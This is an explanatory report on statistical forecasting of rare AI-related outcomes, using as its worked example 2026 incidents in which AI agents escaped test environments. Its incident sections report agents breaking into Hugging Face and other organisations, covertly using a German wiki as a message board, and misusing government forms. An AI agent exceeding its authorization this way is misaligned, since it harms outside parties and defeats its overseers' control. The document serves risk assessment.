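# Forecasting rare AI-related outcomes from few historical cases

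## What makes a forecast from few cases different

A probability forecast states how likely a defined event is to happen by a defined date, as a number between 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow can draw on thousands of earlier days much like today, and will know by tomorrow night whether it rained. A forecaster of a rare outcome has no such quick check and has few past instances to draw on, from none to about a dozen, which is too few to estimate the outcome's frequency precisely.

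Several of the most consequential questions about artificial intelligence (AI) are of this kind: whether an AI system will cause an enormously costly accident, whether someone will use one to kill large numbers of people, and whether one will produce a sudden scientific breakthrough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers, describes the evidence as robust for harms such as AI-generated media, but limited to modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise finds limited real-world exposure to catastrophic risks, and calls their likelihood uncertain. People still need to estimate the probabilities of such outcomes. An insurer that writes a policy on AI accidents, for example, assigns them a probability, at least implicitly.

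### Classes, rates and exposure

Most forecasts of rare outcomes start from a reference class, the set of past cases or periods that the forecaster treats as comparable to the present one. To forecast whether a friend will be late for dinner, for example, someone might look at the friend's last twenty dinners. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If the friend was late to six of the twenty, the base rate is 30%. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* explains what forecasters call the "outside view" as judging by the statistics of similar cases and mostly leaving aside the particulars of the present one.

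The forecaster has to choose a reference class, and the choice changes the estimate. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a set of teaching notes, estimates how likely Joe Biden was, as of November 2021, to be US president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five presidents who left office sooner than that gives 49 out of 53, or 92%. Mortality tables for a man of 78 gave him an 85% chance of surviving the term. The three estimates are fairly close, and no single case determines any of them.

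A forecaster can also choose a reference class whose definition assumes the answer. The same notes describe an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its author put him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", found that none of them had ever won, and adjusted upwards from zero because of his polling. The notes recommend using the simplest class available, or averaging over many ways of defining the class.

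A rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for the event to happen. A courier who cycles 200 kilometres a week will have more punctures than a neighbour who cycles ten, even if their tyres are equally good. With AI, a change in exposure alone can change a forecast. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models are used so heavily that behaviour developers never observed in testing is likely to become prominent after release. Suppose a model does something harmful once in ten million runs. A developer who tests it 100,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. At the same rate per run, users who run it a billion times a day will see it about 100 times a day.

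Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about three times in ten. Skill is improvement in accuracy over a simple baseline, usually the base rate. Someone in the Atacama Desert who predicts every day that it will not rain is nearly always right but has no skill, since anyone who knew the climate could do as well. Scoring rules measure such differences by turning a series of forecasts and outcomes into one number. Past accuracy can mislead when outcomes are rare, because a forecaster who predicts every year that the outcome won't happen is right until the year it does.

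### No cases, a handful, or many small ones

Forecasters have much less evidence for some rare outcomes than for others, and the methods they can use also differ between outcomes.

Some outcomes have no past cases. One is an AI agent carrying out a biological-weapons project by itself. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as running code or using websites to complete a task. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has independently started such a project, obtained the materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen or released one. There are suspected cases if the outcome is defined more broadly to include people who turn to AI for help with a biological weapon. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, relaying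 reporting by the Guardian, describes an alleged plot in India in which police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to look up how to make ricin, a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the chatbots' answers helped. Even when an outcome has no past cases, its probability may not be zero. The lack of cases is more reassuring if the event has had many opportunities to occur.

Other outcomes have between one and a dozen cases. One example is an AI developer's own model breaking into an outside organisation's computers during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating agents that escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) calls this the most serious incident that OpenAI has identified, and says that Meta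 disclosed in August a break-in by one of its models. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports separate incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models and a Google Gemini model reached real systems at three companies. There are only a handful of cases, and the exact number depends on whether they are counted by victim, developer or test, and on whether unauthorised access without damage counts as a "break-in".

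Other outcomes have many small precedents but none of the size in question. One example is the worked question of whether an AI agent acting outside its authorization will cause at least $100 million of damage to outsiders in the next calendar year. There have been many small incidents. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California sued the company in November. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this allegation, and an incident is not necessarily a successful attack. But if the allegation is right, a forecaster who counted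 only public cases would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

Other cases are smaller still. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a car-rental software firm. The firm's infrastructure provider later recovered the database. US banks have been tightening controls on their own agents and have so far had no such incident, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). As of late 2026, no publicly reported case appears to have caused $100 million in damage to outsiders.

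Losses of that size are not unusual for software in general. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports estimates by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group that a global Microsoft outage in November 2026 cost about $7 billion and a nationwide halt to US flights the same month cost $1.9 billion. Neither counts towards the worked question, because investigators pointed to a network-capacity problem in the first case and a router installation in the second, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). But a single failure in widely shared software can evidently cost seventy times the $100 million threshold, so the absence of an agent incident that large is not due to any natural limit on the damage.

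Some experts argue that not all of these questions have answers. In the workshop proceedings *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (National Academies, 2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky argues that it is impossible to predict a single event that either happens or does not, such as a nuclear war next year. He cites an exchange between Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Vinton Cerf, who helped design the Internet's basic protocols. They agreed that the risk of nuclear war was too high but could not agree on whether it had a probability.

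Orlitsky is much more hopeful about rare events that come from a large set of possibilities. During the Second World War, I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new from the number of things seen very rarely. In its simplest form, the method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that have turned up exactly once. Orlitsky and his students applied the formula to a database of more than 50,000 terrorist events in some 12,000 cities between 1992 and 2010. Their predictions for cities with few or no attacks, made from the previous year's data, matched the actual numbers well. David Aldous objected that the method ignores any structure in the data, such as what kind of city draws attacks, and another participant noted that the calculation has to be redone repeatedly as systems change.

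Orlitsky is surely right that no theorem yields the probability of one particular war. A stated probability can still be useful, because a forecaster who answers a hundred unrelated one-off questions leaves a record that others can check. The worked question falls between his two types because it has a yes-or-no answer each year and there are many smaller incidents to draw on.

Counting past cases does not help forecast an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that people have not imagined, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already occurred. A forecasting question can only concern an event that someone has imagined, so low probabilities on every question in a list are no evidence about events missing from the list.

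### Why few cases hurt

The most obvious problem is that chance alone can change a small count by a large proportion. Suppose a type of accident happens twice a decade on average, independently and at a constant rate. About 14% of decades will have no accidents, and another 14% will have four or more. Even a careful observer of a single decade could therefore report a rate of zero or double the true rate. If the average were 200 a decade, the count would fall between roughly 172 and 228 about 95% of the time, so an estimate from one decade would usually be close to the true rate.

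When there are few cases, a forecaster's small choices distort the estimate as much as chance does. In its Biden example, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* counts four US presidents assassinated in 58 terms, or 7%. Only one of the four was more than 288 days into his term, and counting him alone gives 1.7%. The notes settle on 3.5% by intuition. The choice of threshold has a similar effect in *analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, which finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% of the population lowers the rate to 0.2% a year. The rate should be lower, since this is a different question about deadlier events, but 0.2% a year over five centuries amounts to only about one event on which to base a forecast.

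With few cases, it is also easy to find a pattern that is not there. Suppose a forecaster looks for warning signs before four past accidents, and each sign is present half the time anyway. Any one sign has a one-in-sixteen chance of preceding all four accidents by luck. If the forecaster tries twenty unrelated signs, the chance that at least one precedes all four is about 72%. In a well-known example from earthquake science, moderate earthquakes struck near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. Seismologists forecast that the next would come before 1993, but it came in 2004. There had been only five gaps between the earlier earthquakes, ranging from 12 to 32 years.

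A forecast from few cases is hard to check afterwards. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance each year, another gives it 1%, and twenty years pass without it. The chance of that was 36% if the first forecaster was right and 82% if the second was, so the result favours the lower figure by little more than two to one. A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain every day expects about eighteen rainy days in a year and will soon notice an error.

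Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, reviewed expert judgment, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and Delphi, a procedure in which experts revise their estimates over several anonymous rounds. They found fundamental weaknesses in all of them, and advised either protecting the organisation against bad surprises or creating conditions that challenge one's own thinking. Their findings are a strong reason not to trust any one method very far, but a weaker reason to give up forecasting, because protection costs money and somebody has to decide how much to buy.

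### Where the methods come from

Weather forecasters did much of the early work on calibration and skill, because they issue forecasts daily and learn the result almost at once. Seismologists had to account for large earthquakes that are missing from the local record. They found that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so they can estimate how often large ones occur by counting small ones. Researchers who study war and terrorism have long lists of events, but a few cases account for much of the killing, and the people they study react to what governments do.

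When data on a disaster are scarce, engineers can use data on the parts of the system instead. In a fault tree, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, the analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor core, and works out which combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events would produce it. The same paper notes that most work on AI catastrophe is still mainly qualitative. Insurers have to price disasters that none of their customers has yet suffered. *Dark Speculation* proposes applying their practice to AI, with one team writing detailed catastrophe scenarios, underwriters estimating the probability and loss for each, and the two groups repeating the exercise. Where data are missing altogether, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends structured questioning of experts, and simulations that use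 a range of values for each uncertain quantity instead of a single guess.

These fields are useful mainly because their records are long enough to show which forecasting methods beat a plain base rate and which only seemed to. The history of AI incidents is still too short for that. People disagree about whether AI resembles any of these fields closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

### The order of work

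A forecaster starts by defining the rare outcome and counting past cases, then estimates a rate from the count and the exposure. If there are many smaller events, the forecaster extrapolates from them to the size that matters. The forecaster also compares the present with analogs, which are past cases similar enough that what followed them can serve as a forecast, and searches for earlier signals that may show whether the coming year is more dangerous than average. The remaining steps are to combine these estimates with people's judgments, score the forecast when the period ends, and test on past events whether the method has any skill.

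## Stating the outcome and listing the past cases

Nobody can score a forecast that "AI agents might run amok", because people will disagree afterwards about whether it came true. The forecaster has to replace the worry with a question that names the actor, the event, the size it must reach, the deadline and the source that will settle the answer. Written out this way, the worked question is:

> Will one or more AI agents, acting outside their authorization, cause at least $100 million of direct losses to outsiders in a single event that begins in 2027?

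To count here, an AI agent must use a machine-learned model to choose its own actions. It acts outside its authorization when it goes beyond the task and limits set by its developer and its operator (whoever runs the agent), without anyone deliberately steering it into the harm. A criminal who orders an agent to rob a bank is its operator, so the robbery is misuse and belongs in a separate question. Outsiders are everyone except the developer and the operator. Direct losses include stolen or destroyed property, repairs, and income lost while systems are down, but not fines, legal fees or falls in share prices. Losses from the same run, or from agents working together, count as one event.

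The event must happen by the deadline, but reports of it can come much later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a page on which OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most of them happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. If the worked question stopped accepting evidence on 31 December 2027, a large loss that November could easily go uncounted, so the question accepts evidence until the end of 2028. The evidence can come from a court or regulator, the accounts of the organisations that lost money, or a published estimate from an insurer or a loss-modelling firm. If estimates conflict, the question uses the median. If no such source puts the loss at $100 million by the end of 2028, the answer is no. This rule makes a wrong "no" more likely than a wrong "yes", because victims may not disclose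 their losses.

### Borderline cases

Applying these definitions to a real case shows why they need to be detailed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, switched on new software that sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The loss is well over the threshold, but the software followed fixed rules and had no learned model. It is arguable whether the software acted without authorization, because nobody at Knight wanted those orders but Knight had installed the program and turned it on. The loss also fell almost entirely on Knight, the operator.

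Knight therefore doesn't count as a past case for the worked question, for at least two reasons. If the question covered any automated software and losses to anyone, there would be at least one past case instead of none, which would change the estimated rate considerably. Either definition is acceptable, and an insurer of trading firms might well prefer the broader one. But the forecaster has to choose one before looking at the answer, and then use it for both the past cases and the forecast.

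Deliberate attacks don't count, however large the losses, because people direct them. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes one such campaign, reported by the security firm GreyNoise, in which attackers used AI to compromise 395 organisations in 48 countries. An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, concerns a scam platform and lists $75 million in proceeds for the networks that used it. Another entry concerns a trading bot that transferred $200,000 in tokens after a user tricked it. The bot's operator presumably never approved the transfer, but this is also misuse because the user induced it.

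Some cases are still unclear. According to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026), Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly accessed personal data. Until it is known who, if anyone, directed the agent, the forecaster should list the case as unresolved instead of guessing.

No publicly reported case appears to meet the worked question's definition as of December 2026. In the most serious known incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained the ability to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI's losses would not count because it is the developer. According to IBTimes UK, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed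 was five datasets. This suggests a loss far below $100 million, though it is not an estimate of the loss.

### Rules for the list

Before searching, the forecaster should write down which databases, company disclosures, court filings and regulators' notices to read, in which languages and for which dates, and when to stop. Otherwise they may be tempted to search harder wherever the first few cases turned up. The forecaster then sets the inclusion criteria and marks each candidate case yes, no or unclear on each criterion. They should keep rejected cases on file with the reason, so that someone who prefers another definition can recount without starting again.

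METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* applies such rules, but its list still depends on which incidents were selected and published. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, leaving out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Eighteen come from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting cases from evaluations that had turned up more than 100 cheating solutions, so the total of 44 is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. Because 21 of the 24 public cases come from Anthropic's own reports on its models, ranking companies by this list would partly rank them by how much they publish. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

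Near misses, which could have met the definition but were stopped or failed, belong on a separate list. For example, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions a failed attempt to attack the US Education Department's website, by agents that researchers think were linked to OpenAI. Near misses are useful evidence about danger, but counting them with completed events makes it unclear what the total measures.

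The list also needs a column for exposure. Calendar years are the easiest measure, but numbers of agent runs or tests are better when companies publish them. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, reports that the company found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The exposure for these four cases is the number of evaluations of this kind that Anthropic ran, not the 481 million transcripts, because one evaluation can produce many transcripts. The forecaster should leave the cell blank until that number is known.

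### What the databases count

A forecaster can start from an existing collection of cases instead of building a list from nothing. One such collection, the AI Incident Database, has grown quickly and had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). According to Atherton's roundups, it added 108 incidents from November to January and 148 from May to July. The numbering implies that it added 109 from February to April. Reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME.

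The jump from 109 to 148 partly reflects how incidents are added to the database, so it should not be read as a rise of a third in harm. Atherton explains that incidents are added after they happen, sometimes long after, and the latest batch includes events from as early as 2020. He also became interested in fake media around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a large part of the increase of 39. The batch also leaves out several agent incidents from late July because the editors had not processed them by the cutoff. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the totals for past years also change, so a forecaster should record the date of any download.

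Definitions differ too. Our World in Data (2026) describes its series, which comes from the same database, as counting incidents in which AI "caused or nearly caused harm", so the total includes near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates the two. Its definition of an AI incident, as quoted by beSpacific, requires an AI system to have led directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is something that could plausibly lead to such harm. The distinction is sensible, but the hazard category is very wide. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its future models might pose high cybersecurity risks, and the OECD's monitor logged the warning itself as a hazard (OECD, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). A company can therefore raise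 the hazard count by publishing a warning about its own products.

The monitor finds its cases through a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A conference presentation on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. This suggests that much of the rise comes from there being more AI news. It doesn't rule out that AI is becoming more dangerous per use, since the number of news events doesn't measure how much people use AI.

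The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built its tracker by using language models to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* puts 26% of incidents in the "high risk" category of the European Union's AI Act, while an older version, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, put 35% there. Either the mix of incidents or the classification changed, and a forecaster would have to find out which before treating the difference as a trend. Both versions place only 2% of incidents before an AI system's release. The best-known agent break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, often with unreleased models, so a general database is a poor source for counting them.

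### Counting the 2026 agent incidents

The forecaster has to rely on disclosures by the companies, their victims, governments and outside researchers for those break-ins. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained access to systems at three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the misconfigured evaluations back to April. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found a fourth case. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also accessed four other services.

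Other cases became public in other ways. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents using the site as a message board, which OpenAI had known about for weeks. Fortune (2026) then reported that researchers had traced the activity to 12 more websites. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* covers two government accounts, one from India and one concerning four Australian government websites. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* describes milder cases, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

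| Company | Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face and four other services |
| OpenAI | Unauthorised use of wikis and other sites | May to July on one site | Early September | A German wiki and 12 more websites |
| OpenAI | Access to Australian government sites | By September | September | Four websites |
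| Anthropic | Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | From April | By 31 July | Three organisations |
| Anthropic | A fourth break-in | By September | By 10 September | At least one organisation |
| Anthropic | Misuse of online forms and public sites | By late September | 9 October | At least two agencies, most names withheld |
| Meta | Break-in during testing | By August | August | At least one organisation |
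| Google | Gemini model reaches real systems | 2026 | 2026 | Possibly none beyond Anthropic's three |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to Indian firms' systems | By October | 15 October | Several firms, unnamed |

The rows may overlap, so adding up the last column could count some victims twice. For instance, the Indian firms might include some of Anthropic's earlier victims. Google's case is the hardest to place in the table because Cross's report gives a combined figure of three companies for the Claude and Gemini models.

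Suppose the forecaster counts only break-ins, where a model entered a system without permission. That leaves out the wikis and the online forms. It also leaves out the Indian cases, because nobody has published how many there were or whether they are new. The total still depends heavily on what counts as one case.

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Companies whose models broke in | 4 |
| Separate testing set-ups | at most 5 |
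| Models involved | at least 7 |
| Break-ins | 8 |
| Organisations, services and websites reached | at least 14 |

Of the eight break-ins, two were by OpenAI's models, four by Anthropic's, and one each by Meta's and Google's. Anthropic's four count as one set-up because, as Stan reports, the same outside partner built all of those evaluations. The count of models includes at least two in the Hugging Face attack and three in Anthropic's first three cases. Counting each running agent separately would add hundreds from the Hugging Face attack alone, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

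Broader definitions give much larger totals. For example, counting every organisation that OpenAI had warned about its agents gives more than 100. The total also depends on the unit counted. In one of Anthropic's milder cases, its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, which could count as 20 actions, one victim or one episode.

The right unit for the worked question is the break-in, because the question adds up the losses of everyone hit in a single event. The forecaster therefore has eight small events and none of $100 million. If the question were about how many firms will need to rebuild their systems, the number of victims would matter more.

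### What the dates hide

Almost none of these cases were disclosed before July 2026, but many have been disclosed since. The cases on OpenAI's page happened from January onward and cluster in May and June. Event dates are the right ones for calculating a rate, but they make recent months look safer than they were, because people have had less time to discover what happened in them. OpenAI says it has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, so part of the decline after June may well be real, but the list isn't enough to determine how much.

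The number of known cases depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. By contrast, Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that none of the affected firms in India had noticed anything and that the government heard of the cases from the AI companies. Outside checks have also been limited. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI let independent auditors of the Hugging Face attack see only one week of data.

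How a developer labels an incident can also affect whether it appears in a list of past cases. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, but regarded the wiki activity as "misalignment", meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and did not announce it in the same way. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. This may explain part of the gap California alleges between the number of incidents OpenAI made public and the higher number it gave investigators. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the higher number also exceeds what outside researchers had found.

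Since 9 October, the US government has required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, so more cases will probably become known even if agents behave no worse than before. A forecaster should mark that date on the list and be very wary of comparing totals from before and after it.

### Are the cases independent?

Most simple methods for estimating a rate assume that events are independent. Anthropic's four cases clearly fit that assumption poorly, because one partner built all four tests, and a mistake in a partner's setup can make such an event possible for every model tested.

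Suppose there are four tests a year, each with a 10% chance of letting a model out. If the tests are independent, the chance of a year with no escapes is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the chance of four escapes is one in 10,000. Now suppose the four tests share a set-up that has a 10% chance of being faulty each year, and that a fault lets a model out in every test. The average is still 0.4 escapes a year, but 90% of years have none and 10% have four. A forecaster who saw four escapes in one year and treated them as independent would conclude that escapes are very common, even though one uncommon fault might have caused all four.

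Treating the four cases as one would overcorrect, because what a model does once it is out is at least partly new evidence each time. The partner's set-up gave the models an opening, but the models differed and used it differently. One scanned about 9,000 targets, and another got into a production database.

The same problem arises across companies in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says that the institute identified 19 events in the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another lab's models. The institute had given all the agents live internet access. Adding every event to the list of break-ins would raise the total from eight to 27, while adding the test as a single case would raise it to nine.

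A forecaster can account for dependence between cases by recording the company, model, testing partner and suspected cause of each one, and grouping cases that share a cause. The forecaster can then estimate the rate twice, once from the eight break-ins and once from the five or fewer set-ups. The dependence hardly matters if both estimates lead to the same decision. Otherwise, the forecast should give a wider range, and finding out whether Meta's and Google's cases share a cause with the others would be more useful than finding another small incident.

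## Estimating a rate from no events or a few

The list for the worked question contains eight small break-ins and no loss of $100 million. Dividing the number of such losses by the number of years gives a rate of zero, but a forecaster who reported 0% would be claiming the event cannot happen. Statisticians have several methods for making a more sensible estimate from few or no events. The methods differ mainly in what the forecaster believes before looking at the record, and with so few events this prior belief can matter more than the data.

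### Counting trials

Some records consist of trials, such as flights or surgical operations, in which the event either happened or did not. If it happened in none of n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial at about 3/n. For a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death, the bound is 3%. The rule works because, if the true probability is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher p, the chance is below 5%. The approximation is good above about 30 trials. With four trials, 3/n gives 75%, while the exact bound is 53%.

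The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk, which is useful to someone such as a regulator deciding whether a safety test was large enough. A forecaster who used the bound as a best estimate would usually overstate the risk.

The oldest formula for a best estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of events in n trials. Laplace derived it by assuming that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. The Jeffreys prior adds half an event and half a non-event instead, which gives (s + 0.5)/(n + 1). It puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 or 1, so it suits events that the forecaster expects to be either very rare or nearly certain.

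| Record | Events ÷ trials | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2.0% | 1.5% | – |
| 3 in 100 | 3% | 3.9% | 3.5% | – |

Laplace's estimate is about twice Jeffreys' when there have been no events, but the two nearly agree by the third event. Both work reasonably well when there are dozens of trials and the forecaster knows little else. With few trials they can give absurd estimates, because both start from a 50% chance on the first trial. As *Base Rates and Reference Classes* points out, Laplace's rule would have given even odds that the first US president would resign.

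### Counting events over time

Accidents at a port can happen at any moment, and more than once a year, so they do not divide into separate trials. If they happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, and statisticians can use the number observed to calculate a 95% interval for the average. For any average outside that interval, the probability of a count at least as extreme as the one observed is less than 2.5%.

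| Events seen | 95% interval for the average | What it means if the record covers ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | Anything from never to once in 2.7 years |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | Once in 400 years to once in 1.8 years |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | Once in 16 years to once in 1.1 years |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | Once in 4.5 years to once in 9 months |

The upper end for zero events is 3.7, not 3 as in the rule of three, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

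A forecaster who has seen one event in ten years therefore cannot tell a once-a-decade risk from one that is many times rarer or several times more common. After six events, the top of the interval is still six times the bottom. For the eight break-ins of 2026 the interval is 3.5 to 15.8, and for the five testing set-ups behind them it is 1.6 to 11.7. These intervals allow only for chance, and would be wider if they also allowed for undiscovered break-ins.

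An interval does not tell the forecaster which single number to report. The gamma-Poisson model does, by combining the record with a prior estimate of the rate. The forecaster expresses the prior as a imaginary events in b units of exposure. After s real events in T units, the estimated rate is (a + s)/(b + T), and the chance of at least one event in the next t units is

1 − [(b + T)/(b + T + t)]^(a + s).

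Suppose ports of a certain type have a serious crane accident about once in 20 years, and one such port has had three in the last ten. A forecaster who treats the general record as one event in 20 years estimates the port's rate at (1 + 3)/(20 + 10), or 0.13 a year, and the chance of an accident next year at 12%. The port's own record alone would give 26%. The general record deserves more weight the more closely this port resembles the others, and the forecaster can set that weight by scaling a and b by the same factor. A prior of ten events in 200 years has the same rate as one in 20, but the port's three accidents would move the estimate much less.

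The gamma-Poisson model is usually the best choice when exposure varies from year to year, because T can be measured in hours or flights. It does badly when one cause produces several events at once, as happened with Anthropic's four break-ins.

### When to start counting

Laplace's rule looks easy to apply to the worked question. There have been no events, so the forecaster only has to count the years up to the end of 2026.

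| Start | Reason for starting there | Years | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | A workshop at Dartmouth College founds AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 4 | 17% | 10% |
| 2025 | Companies begin to use agents widely | 2 | 25% | 17% |

The three forecasters agree that the event has never happened, but they start counting from different dates, so the highest of their estimates from Laplace's rule is 18 times the lowest. The estimate also depends on the length of a trial. Counting from 2025 in months instead of years raises the estimated chance for 2027 from 25% to 32% on the same evidence.

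This problem also arises outside AI. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* asks how far back to count when estimating the chance of a military conflict between France and the United States, and whether to include the Quasi-War, their naval conflict of 1798 to 1800. A longer record contains more evidence, but its early years may have very little bearing on the present. For the worked question, 1956 is clearly too early a start. Hardly any agents of the relevant kind existed before 2022, so the lack of losses in those years is almost no evidence about whether agents are safe.

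The usual remedy is to count units of exposure instead of years. Suppose, for illustration, that use of AI agents has doubled every year, and call the amount of use in 2026 one unit. The years 2023 to 2026 then contain 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 units, or 1.875 in total. Starting in 2025 lowers the total to 1.5, and starting in 1956 raises it to about 2. The start date matters much less than it does when counting years, because the early years had little use.

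Counting this way also shows that the lack of events so far is weak evidence of a low rate. If use doubles again, 2027 will contain 2 units, more than the 1.875 units in all earlier years combined. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 3/1.875, or 1.6 events per unit, so the record does not rule out a $100 million loss every year at the 2026 level of use.

The forecaster still has to choose what kind of exposure to count. To estimate the rate of $100 million losses, it may be better to count only the hours when agents had access to payment systems or other companies' servers.

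### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a useful test of these formulas because the programme is over and the number of losses is known. The Shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

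| Estimate before Challenger's last flight | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 12.5% |
| Laplace | 3.8% |
| Jeffreys | 2.0% |
| Engineers | about 1% |
| Managers | 0.001% |
| **Final record, 2 in 135** | **1.5%** |

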